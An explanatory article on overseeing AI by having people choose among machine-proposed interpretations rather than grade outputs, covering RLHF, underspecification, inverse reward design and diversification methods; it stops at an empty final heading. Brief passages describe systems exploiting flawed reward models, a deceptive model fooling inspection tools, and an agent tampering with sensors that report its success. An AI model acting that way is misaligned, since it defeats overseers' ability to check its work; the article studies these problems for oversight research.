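# Choosing among machine-proposed interpretations as a way to oversee AI

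## What does it mean to choose an interpretation instead of grading an answer?

People oversee an AI system largely by examining what it did and giving feedback that changes what it does next. Most of this feedback is *grading*, meaning feedback on outputs, such as a score, a correct/incorrect label or a preference between two answers. Alternatively, the system can propose several *interpretations*, or hypotheses, of what the person might want, and the person picks the right one. Each interpretation is precise enough to determine behaviour in new cases.

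### How systems learn from grades

Grading rests on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made it an explicit assumption of their research programme at the AI company DeepMind that, for many tasks, a person can evaluate an outcome more easily than produce the right behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same reason for the method's success with language models, where telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less effort than writing a good one.

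In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect grades on its answers, and fit a model to those grades. A grade can be a rating from one to five, a thumbs up or down, or a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, no human grader is needed. Much of the detail in the grades goes unused. Lambert notes that several teams collected preferences on an eight-point scale but then kept only which answer won.

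The product of the second step is a *reward model*, a reward function learned from grades. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of action, which developers then train or program a system to maximise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, work through a real pair of answers to a question about who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred that. The usual statistical model ties such a preference to the unknown rewards r(A) and r(B) of the two answers:

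P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A's reward is higher by 2, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes the recorded preferences most probable. In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get high rewards. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because a system that optimises hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit its flaws.

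The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If a person compares two outputs that are the same in every respect that matters, the difference is zero and each output has a 50% chance of being chosen.

### What a grade leaves open

Suppose a user who lives in London tells a scheduling assistant to "keep my mornings free". The instruction has at least three sensible readings. On the strict reading, the assistant accepts no meetings before noon local time, wherever the user is. On the urgency reading, it does the same but makes an exception for meetings that cannot wait. On the home-time reading, it accepts no meetings before noon London time, even when the user is elsewhere.

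| Request | Strict reading | Urgency reading | Home-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine meeting, 9 a.m., user in London | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Urgent meeting, 9 a.m., user in London | Decline | Accept | Decline |
| Routine meeting, 9 a.m., user in New York (2 p.m. in London) | Decline | Decline | Accept |

In an ordinary week the user stays at home and nothing goes wrong, so all three readings produce the same calendar and earn the same grade. A user who prefers this calendar to one with a 9 a.m. meeting has ruled out an assistant that ignores the instruction. But full marks in a hundred more ordinary weeks would not show what the assistant will do in New York.

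This is *underspecification*, when several interpretations fit all the feedback so far but differ in new cases. The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They applied it to any training process that could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out test data. Which of these models the process returns is arbitrary. They varied details that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting point, in medical imaging, language processing and other applications. The resulting models did equally well on the ordinary test but performed differently on tests designed to probe them. Similarly, the interpretation a scheduling assistant learns could depend on a random number.

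Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a problem similar to the calendar one. Their imagined assistant arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. "Book restaurants" and "book whatever Alice prefers" fit that history equally well, but they lead to different bookings once she wants video calls. They also produced the effect in agents trained on a simple grid game. The agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them, and shields gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so gathering shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all dead, but these agents kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, even though every reward in training had been correct.

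Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. They also found that training on 100-step episodes fixed the failure in this example, because the agents encountered stretches without monsters and learned to go for apples. Grading over a wider range of situations works if somebody foresees which situations matter, but a person who asks for free mornings is probably not thinking about New York.

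Asking people to spell everything out doesn't solve this problem. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that a description fixing every detail of a picture would approach the size of the picture itself. Every usable request leaves details out, and this causes problems when the missing details matter. According to Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, language models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request without mentioning that there are others.

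### The four steps of choosing

Choosing brings the competing readings into the open before the difference costs anything. The procedure has four steps.

1. A *proposer*, the system that generates the candidate interpretations, produces several that fit everything the person has said and approved so far. For the calendar these are the strict, urgency and home-time readings. Together they make up the *candidate set*.
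2. An interface presents the candidates to the person, perhaps as three sentences, perhaps as three versions of a week in New York.
3. The *chooser*, the person who selects among the candidates, picks one. Say the user picks the urgency reading.
4. The pick governs behaviour in new cases. When a client's system fails at 8 a.m. the following month, the assistant books the call. When a colleague proposes a routine 9 a.m. meeting in New York, the assistant declines it.

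The two kinds of feedback differ at the last step. A grade applies to one calendar, and the training process has to extrapolate from it to all the others, whereas a pick applies to the rule that generates calendars. How many more bits of information a pick can provide depends on how many candidates there are and how likely each one was beforehand. The pick need not be final. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) lowers the probability of candidates that conflict with a person's answer instead of deleting them, because people make mistakes.

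However, grading an answer and choosing an interpretation can be seen as the same act with different sets of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly all feedback as a more or less rational choice from a set of options, made by someone with a reward function in mind. Their account requires a set of options and a mapping from each option to the behaviour it stands for. When a person compares two robot movements, the options are the movements and each stands for itself. When a person punishes a robot, they are in effect choosing the behaviour they expected over the behaviour the robot showed. When a designer picks a reward function from a list, each option stands for what a system would do if it maximised that function.

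A user can choose between interpretations by comparing two outputs, if the outputs are chosen well. For example, a system could show the user two calendars for a day in New York, one with a routine 9 a.m. meeting and one without. The user's preference is formally a grade, but it also decides between the home-time reading and the other two. This works because the proposer represents the readings explicitly and looks for a case on which they disagree, whereas ordinary grading uses whatever cases come up. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the limiting case for a robot that learns from comparisons. If the person attends only to the features in doubt, and the two movements being compared agree on those features, the model gains no information from the answer.

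### What the candidates can be, and how a person sees them

Researchers have used four kinds of thing as candidates, and "keep my mornings free" could take the form of any of them.

The interpretations a person chooses among could be reward functions. One might subtract ten points for every meeting before noon, another only for routine ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of Alice, who tunes the reward function of a flight-buying agent until it picks the right flight from a list. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one, and the next time it buys one. The paper's method instead offers her a small set of reward functions that differ on price and overnight travel, so her choice shows how she weighs a lower price against avoiding an overnight flight. Simulated designers made the choices in the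 experiments, so it remains open whether real designers could.

The candidates could also be plain-language readings of the request. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list up to five interpretations of an ambiguous question, each with its own answer. For "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should list one reading where the budget applies to both genres and another where it applies only to the thrillers.

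The interpretations could be short programs, one comparing a meeting's start time with the local clock and another comparing it with the clock in London. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write candidate database queries for a question in English, and people who could not program then chose among the queries.

The interpretations could also be trained models, each with some explanation of how it decides. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both label every photograph correctly. Their method trains several classifiers at once, requiring each to fit the labelled photographs and pushing them to disagree on unlabelled ones. The selection is made after training.

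Whatever a candidate is, the interface can show it as text or a formula, through its behaviour on examples, or through an account of its internal workings. The non-programmers in the study by Zhong and colleagues saw a tiny made-up database and said which output was correct, without reading any code. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to choose a classifier in the cow and camel case. A person can label a single picture of a cow in a desert, or look at heat maps that mark the part of each image a classifier relied on and keep the classifier whose maps fall on the animal. The desert cow is a *discriminating example*, an input on which the candidates behave differently, so that judging the behaviour decides between them. In the calendar case, a routine 9 a.m. meeting in New York is also a discriminating example.

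The chooser's task depends on how the interpretation is presented. Someone who reads "no meetings before noon in your home time zone" has to work out what that implies for a trip. With examples, the chooser can see the implications directly, but only for the cases shown. An account of internal workings could in principle expose a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues suggest this use, but warn that a deceptive model might learn to fool the inspection tools as well.

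### Two conditions

The scheme works only if the right candidate is in the set. Perhaps the user wanted unbroken time to write, so a stream of chat messages at ten o'clock is as bad as a meeting, and none of the three readings covers that. The user will probably pick the closest one, and the assistant will then apply a wrong rule that the user appears to have endorsed. Zhong and colleagues' interface includes an option to reject every candidate, which helps when the user notices that the right one is missing. They call the share of cases in which the set contains a right answer the *candidate ceiling*, and no chooser can be right more often than that.

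The person must also be able to recognise the right candidate. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two database queries meant to find the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. One matches first names instead of students, so if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it wrongly returns "Alice". Even an expert would find the error hard to spot in the code, but it is obvious from the query's result on a table with two Alices.

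A longer list is more likely to contain the right interpretation but is harder to choose from. Mindermann and colleagues worry that choosing from a large set of reward functions would be difficult, and that choosing between even two can be if they differ in many respects at once. Saparina and Lapata consider at most five interpretations of a request and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more.

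Choosing an interpretation depends on users being able to recognize the right one, just as the approach of Leike and colleagues depends on outcomes being easy to evaluate. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the other. A user can tell that last week's calendar was good by remembering the week, but to tell whether a scheduling rule is right, they must judge it on weeks that haven't happened yet.

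## How much can a choice between interpretations teach that grades cannot?

A hundred good grades for weeks at home give a scheduling assistant no evidence about New York, and more grading may not fix this. Research on *reward learning*, which means inferring a reward function from what a person does or says, has found that some questions stay open no matter how much feedback of the same kind is collected.

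### What more of the same feedback cannot settle

The earliest results concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone behave well and works backwards to the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is the best possible, and there are a great many. They always include the one that gives zero to everything, because then no behaviour is better than any other. So an assistant that has watched a user decline a hundred 9 a.m. meetings could conclude that a free morning is worth ten points to the user, that it is worth fifty, or that the user doesn't care about anything. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives, which is a sensible rule of thumb but adds no evidence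 about the user.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by five, for example, doesn't change which calendar is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when ambiguity matters. They treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish the two reward functions. They treat what the reward function is used for, such as finding the best behaviour, as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every such pair.

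Suppose a person compares complete courses of action and makes random errors according to the formula used in RLHF. Even unlimited comparisons then leave two things about the reward function undetermined. First, it may contain extra bonuses for entering a situation, as long as a matching penalty for leaving cancels each one. Researchers call this *potential shaping*, and it never changes which behaviour is best. Second, the comparisons don't determine the reward for events that cannot happen in their setting, and this can do real damage. If nobody travels in any of the calendars, the reward for a 9 a.m. meeting in New York could be anything. A person who never made mistakes would reveal even less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in value.

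Demonstrations leave more uncertainty about a user's reward function than comparisons do. Suppose that accepting a call at 11:30 is equally likely to lead to a short conversation or a long one, and that declining is worth 4 points. One candidate reward function gives 10 points for a short call and 0 for a long one, and a rival gives 0 for a short call and 10 for a long one. Accepting is worth 5 points on average under both, so a user with either reward function accepts every time. Now suppose a new client's calls always run long. Accepting them is worth 0 points under one candidate and 10 under the other, and years of watching the user would not have shown which is right. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that whenever an action has different consequences in a new setting, a reward function can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still assign that action any value. The proof requires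 rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they do here.

One question about a short past call and a long one would settle the matter. Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two sources of feedback with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They add that most sources have similar blind spots unless the data come from several environments.

The new question could call for a different kind of grade instead of a choice between interpretations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that learn both an average reward and a spread for each answer. Preferences between pairs of answers cannot determine both because, for example, adding the same amount to every average leaves all the preferences unchanged. Also grading each answer on its own, against two fixed thresholds, is enough to determine both.

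### Separating what people want from their mistakes

The results so far assume that the system knows how people turn their goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. Suppose our user asks for free mornings but accepts a 9 a.m. meeting whenever one particular colleague insists. Three explanations predict the same calendar: the user wants free mornings but finds this colleague hard to refuse, the user wants exactly what happened, or the user hates free mornings but is very bad at filling them.

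Each account pairs a reward function R with a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. One of the simplest accounts is that the person wants whatever they do. Another is that they want nothing and act as they do regardless. And for any sensible account (p, R), there is a reversed one in which the person wants the opposite but acts against what they want. The reversed account fits equally well and is about as simple, since its program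 needs little more than two added minus signs.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could make any account short. It also does not show that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, reasoning that human biases are numerous and vary in strength from case to case.

They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it cannot learn from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

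A choice between interpretations is one way to bring in such an assumption. The assistant could ask the user whether Tuesday's 9 a.m. meeting was a lapse or a legitimate exception. The theorem still applies, because the answer is itself more behaviour. The assistant has to assume that the user answers truthfully and knows what they want. Most people would accept that assumption for a question about meetings. It is less safe in general, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

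### The value of an answer in bits

When a question does separate the candidates, we can calculate how much the answer teaches. Suppose the only doubt about "keep my mornings free" is when the morning ends. There are eight equally likely interpretations, with cut-offs every half hour from 9:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. Finding the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, or three perfect yes/no answers that each halve the list. The expected information gain from one answer is

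information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | right candidate)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of unpredictability. H(answer) measures how unpredictable the answer is beforehand. H(answer | right candidate) measures how unpredictable it would be to somebody who already knew the right candidate, so it is the part that comes from the person's mistakes.

A grade on a 3 p.m. meeting provides no information, because all eight candidates allow it. Seven of the eight forbid a 9:45 meeting, so a user who never makes mistakes objects seven times out of eight. Each objection eliminates only the 9:30 cut-off and provides 0.19 bits. One time in eight the user approves, which leaves only that cut-off and provides 3 bits. The average is 0.54 bits. An 11:15 meeting splits the candidates evenly, so a grade on it provides a full bit if the user is always right and 0.53 bits if the user is right 90%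 of the time.

The user could instead pick directly from the eight cut-offs. If the pick is right with probability a, and the mistakes fall evenly on the other seven candidates, then

information gain = 3 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/7)

| Feedback | Accuracy | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade where all eight candidates agree | Any | 0 |
| Grade where seven of eight agree | 100% | 0.54 |
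| Yes/no question that splits them evenly | 90% | 0.53 |
| Pick from all eight | 100% | 3.00 |
| Pick from all eight | 90% | 2.25 |
| Pick from all eight | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pick from all eight | 12.5% (guessing) | 0 |

At 90% accuracy, a pick from eight candidates teaches about four times as much as a yes/no answer of the same accuracy. At about 48% accuracy, which is still nearly four times the chance rate, a pick teaches no more than that 90%-accurate yes/no answer. The advantage of choosing therefore depends on how well people recognise the right candidate. They would probably do so nearly always when the candidates are cut-off times, but less reliably when they are eight reward functions written as formulas.

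The kind of mistake people make also matters. If the candidates come in lookalike pairs and the chooser only ever confuses a candidate with its twin, a pick with 50% accuracy still yields 2 bits of information. The system also needs a roughly correct estimate of the chooser's accuracy. If it assumes 90% when the truth is 50%, it will assign 90% probability to interpretations that are wrong half the time.

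### Diversify and Disambiguate

The calculation assumes eight candidates that fit the data and differ from one another. Ordinary training is a poor way to get such candidates, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that works, and several networks trained separately often learn the same one. Diversify and Disambiguate, the method that Lee and colleagues illustrated with cows and camels, avoids this problem by training the candidates together.

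The method starts with one neural network that has several output *heads*, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training uses labelled photographs, where every head must give the right answer, and unlabelled ones from the setting where the classifier will eventually work. It minimises the sum of three quantities, with adjustable weights on the last two:

- each head's errors on the labelled photographs
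- the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how far one head's answer helps to predict the other's
- the gap between each head's overall mix of answers and the expected mix, which stops a head from calling everything a camel.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels on grass and on sand, with all four combinations equally common. If one head recognises the animal and the other recognises the background, neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is zero. If both recognise the background, their mutual information is one bit, even if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other. A head that contradicts another on every picture is still relying on the same feature, which is why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement.

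To choose between the heads, the system ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that predicts the most of those labels correctly.

In 2022, Diversify and Disambiguate reported results on photographs of water birds and land birds, where every water bird in training appeared on water and every land bird on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, its method reached 82.4% accuracy with two heads, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which pushes the models to react differently to small changes in their input, reached 33.4%. With four labels from the new setting, Diversify and Disambiguate beat two rival methods that had 128. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, it scored 90.4%,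 against 86.7% for the next best method. It did less well on a dataset of celebrity faces, scoring 55.0% on the hardest group against 81.1% for a rival that had extra annotations for tuning. Without those annotations, the rival fell to 40.6%.

The labels in these experiments came from the benchmark datasets, so the results show that the method can produce useful candidates and that correct labels can separate them, but not how people would choose among them.

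### Later methods

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested the method alongside a similar one from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini and colleagues, 2022). The performance of both methods depended on how often the right and wrong patterns agreed on the unlabelled examples. Diversify and Disambiguate works best when they agree on half of the examples, and the other method when they agree on none. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from these proportions. Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect chooser throughout, so the losses came entirely from the candidates. They also found no meaningful benefit from more than two candidates, so asking these methods for eight heads does not guarantee eight useful interpretations.

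*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addressed the sensitivity to unlabelled data. Its method, ACE, makes the heads disagree only on the examples where they already differ most, and the developer sets the minimum share of such examples. ACE beat the older methods when the minimum was 10% and the patterns differed on 10% of examples, but it did poorly when the minimum was 50% and the patterns differed on fewer than half.

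Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in AI oversight, in which an AI agent may tamper with the sensors meant to show whether it did its job. "The outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" fit all the trustworthy training data equally well. No person had to choose between these interpretations, because in this benchmark the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. When the two heads' predictions differ, the one predicting "bad" must therefore be right. The best specialised detector outperformed ACE on both datasets, though ACE came within 1% of it on one. Daniels and colleagues caution that heads can also learn to differ on irrelevant features.

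Other recent work looks for candidates among models that already perform about equally well. *DIVERSE* (2026) avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a trained image classifier and searching for settings that change its predictions but preserve its accuracy. For decision trees, which are much simpler models, *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the near-optimal ones and uses their disagreements to choose which examples to label.

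Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, brought the approach to reward models. They put 100 heads on a reward model and trained them all on the same general collection of preferences. Each head starts from a different fixed random component, which helps to keep the heads from becoming identical. A new user, or a new kind of task, then supplies a few comparisons between answers. The weight of each head k becomes

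wₖ ∝ e^(−number of comparisons that head k gets wrong)

and the system scores new answers with the weighted average of the heads. A head with no mistakes gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with two. This amounts to treating each comparison as about 73% reliable, so one careless answer does not eliminate a good head.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. Reweighting the heads gave 86.5% with one comparison per task, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so ten comparisons were not enough to find them. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 94.0% to 95.0% with ten comparisons. The method did not help on four datasets where the inputs had changed rather than the preferences. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that no head or combination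 of heads behaved correctly on those datasets, in which case no choice among them could have worked.

### When a grade is already a choice

In hypothesis reweighting the user only compares answers, and in Diversify and Disambiguate the user only labels pictures. Both tasks are grading, but both also select an interpretation, which suggests that grading and choosing differ only in degree.

This is largely right, and the idea is old. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes an algorithm that Cohn and colleagues published in 1994, which requests labels only for inputs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. *DISCO* (2025) shortens benchmarks on the same principle, by keeping the test questions on which models disagree most. Mindermann and colleagues likewise offer the designer a set of reward functions that differ on the points in doubt. In the calendar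 example, an error-free grade on an 11:15 meeting rules out half of the eight candidates, and grades on two more well-chosen meetings identify the cut-off. The user never has to see a list of interpretations, but the system still needs one to find such meetings.

The system also needs trustworthy answers on the inputs it selects. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents in the situations that separate the intended goal from a substitute, and assumes the reward is correct there. It notes that in practice rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. A person asked about an unfamiliar situation may be just as unreliable.

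The remaining difference is how much information one answer can give. A yes/no grade gives at most one bit, while a pick from N candidates can give log₂ N. People can compare only so many candidates at once, which limits this advantage. A perfect pick from five readings gives 2.3 bits, so it saves one or two questions. Those extra questions may be worth asking if people judge concrete cases more accurately than they judge rules. With eight candidates, three yes/no questions that each split the candidates evenly give 1.59 bits in total if answered with 90% accuracy. A single pick has to be right about 77% of the time to match that. A user who would pick the right rule only 60% of the time should be shown three meetings to grade instead.

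## How does a system learn from a choice between reward functions?

The calculations so far used a fixed probability that a person picks the right candidate. With reward functions, the chance of a mistake should depend on the options, because people can easily confuse two functions that lead to almost equally good behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues' method, Active Inverse Reward Design, uses a formula with this property to learn from a series of choices. The formula comes from earlier work on a designer who writes one reward function without help.

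### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. Her function worked on her test maps, but many others would have worked too, including some with a heavy penalty for lava. A robot that knows which maps she used can work out that she might have meant any of these.

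They call the function Alice writes the *proxy reward* and the one she has in mind the *true reward*. The probability that she writes a particular proxy is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

- w̃ is the list of weights in the proxy, such as −1 for each step on grass, and w* is the list of weights in the true reward.
- M̃ is the training environment, here the maps without lava.
- ξ is a course of action that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows the proxy, and E is the average over the courses of action it might take.
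- φ(ξ) lists the features of that course of action, such as the number of steps on grass. Multiplying each feature by its true weight and adding up the results gives w* · φ(ξ), the true value of the behaviour.
- β measures how reliable the designer is. At zero she writes functions at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always writing one of the best.
- ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to one over all the proxies she could have written.

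The more a proxy leads to behaviour in training that is good under the true reward, the more likely Alice is to write it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy she wrote. Two candidate rewards that differ only in their weight for lava make her proxy equally likely, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before.

The robot then plans cautiously by sampling possible true rewards from the posterior and choosing the route that does best when each step is scored by the least favourable sample. On test maps with about 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into a known terrain type. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The classifier also made it harder for the cautious robot to find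 weights on the raw observations that explained the behaviour Alice's proxy produced.

Caution can also make a system miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better.

### The flight example

Active Inverse Reward Design uses those questions. In its flight example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She prefers a $7 flight because it is nonstop, so she adds a penalty of 5 for each stopover. The agent now picks the $7 flight, and she stops revising the reward function without having thought about overnight flights.

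The following details fit these prices. Costs are in dollars, and the reward is minus the cost.

| Flight | Stopovers | Overnight? | True cost to Alice | Cost under her proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | 14 | 11 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | 10 | 7 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 13 | 13 |

The $7 flight is best for any overnight penalty below $6, so Alice's proxy gives almost no evidence about whether her penalty is $3 or zero. If her next choice is between two nonstop flights, an overnight one for $6 and a daytime one for $8, the agent will buy the overnight flight, although she would rather pay the extra $2.

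The method offers Alice two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One counts only the price and picks the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for an overnight flight and picks the $8 flight. Both are poor, since neither picks the $7 flight she wants most. But she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, so she chooses the function with the overnight penalty. Both flights have one stopover, so her choice suggests that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

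The formula shows how much the system should learn from this. Suppose β is 1 and, before the question, overnight penalties of $3 and zero are equally likely. Alice would choose the function with the overnight penalty 73% of the time if her true penalty is $3, and 12% of the time if it is zero. Her choice therefore raises the probability of the $3 penalty from 50% to 86%. If β were 0.5, the probability would rise only to 70%, because a less reliable designer's answer is weaker evidence.

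We can do the same calculation for the function Alice wrote by herself. Suppose a third of the functions she could have written lead to each flight. The probability that she would write one that leads to the $7 flight is then 94% if her true penalty is $3, and 98% if it is zero. Seeing her function therefore lowers the probability of the $3 penalty only from 50% to 49%.

### Why poor options are useful

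A designer who never makes mistakes and can choose any reward function will always choose one that produces the best available behaviour, so asking her again produces the same answer. If the system picks the options instead, it can leave out the best one and learn how she ranks the rest. With ten functions that lead to ten different behaviours, an unrestricted choice has ten possible outcomes, but a series of comparisons can distinguish all 3,628,800 possible rankings.

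Observing behaviour has a similar limit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what is best for them. If the observer can assume only that the learner's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, they can find out which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the others. If the learner instead keeps making mistakes at the rates given by an exponential formula like the one above, the observer can recover those values too.

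The ranking of poor options matters because the best option may not be available next time. Alice will sometimes have to choose between a night flight and a stopover.

### How the method chooses its questions

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question. A *discrete query* is a short list of complete reward functions, like the two in the flight example. A *feature query* fixes most of the weights and lets the person set the others. Alice might get a slider for the overnight penalty, with the price weight fixed at −1 and the stopover weight at 0. When she moves the slider past $2, the agent's pick changes from the $6 flight to the $8 one. She can stop where she likes the result.

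A feature query covers many reward functions at once without listing them. It also addresses the worry that people will struggle to compare functions that differ in many weights. To make the calculation manageable, the method treats a single slider as having nine positions. With three sliders, it treats each as having three positions, which gives 27 reward functions.

The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which was calculated earlier for the cut-off times. It therefore doesn't favour questions Alice would answer at random.

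Checking every possible question would take too long, because a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five. The method instead builds a set greedily, starting with one random function and repeatedly adding the one that most increases the expected information gain. This takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, it worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets.

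Learning from the answer also takes less computation when the set is small. To scale the probabilities in the formula, Inverse Reward Design has to work out the behaviour produced by every function Alice could have written. With a list of five, the system has only five behaviours to work out, and it can do so in advance.

One drawback of choosing questions by information gain is that some information about a reward function doesn't affect what the agent should do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a system seeking information about the reward may ask for precise values in situations it has already learned to avoid. For example, it could ask Alice whether a third stopover is as bad as paying $40 more or $60 more, even though it would never book a flight with three stopovers.

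Alice could also compare flights instead of reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues made every query answerable by looking at the resulting behaviour, so in practice she may do that. They argue that reward functions are still a good source of questions because there are usually far fewer of them than possible courses of action, and because each resulting behaviour is the best one for some goal, which should make it easier to understand than a random one. They did not test these arguments on people.

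### What the experiments showed

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the flight task, an agent chooses among 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly generated features. In the navigation task, it moves around a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. In most runs, the system started with a million candidates for the true reward function, all equally likely, and asked 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then measured its *regret* in new environments, which is how much less true reward it earned than the best possible behaviour would have.

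One experiment compared randomly chosen lists of different sizes with full Inverse Reward Design, in which the designer can pick any function. It used 10,000 possible true rewards, because the full method required too much computation with a million. Larger sets did better on the first question, since the answer quickly shows roughly what the best behaviour is. But after as few as five questions, small random lists led to lower regret than full Inverse Reward Design repeated the same number of times. Lists of five chosen for their information gain did even better.

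The method also worked when the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features and the functions shown to the chooser were only simple weighted sums. The system could learn the true reward because it learns from the behaviour each function produces. When the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, its candidates did not include the right one. More answers then made it more confident in a wrong candidate, and it performed badly in new environments.

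The experimenters used no human participants. They generated every answer from the same formula that the system used to interpret it, with β set to 0.5 in both places. The results therefore show that the algorithm can learn from a chooser whose mistakes follow that formula exactly, but they don't show whether people can choose well between reward functions.

The formula also leaves out how hard the options are to read. A simulated chooser's accuracy depends only on the true value of the resulting behaviours, so judging 20 unfamiliar weights is no harder for it than judging one. Longer lists reduced total regret in the experiments, but Mindermann and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that people would answer them as well as shorter ones.

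A real system would also have to estimate β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed value for all of a person's answers. It proposes varying β so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. Designers could also lower β for questions that people find hard to read, but they would first have to measure how often people get such questions wrong.

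### Treating all feedback as choices

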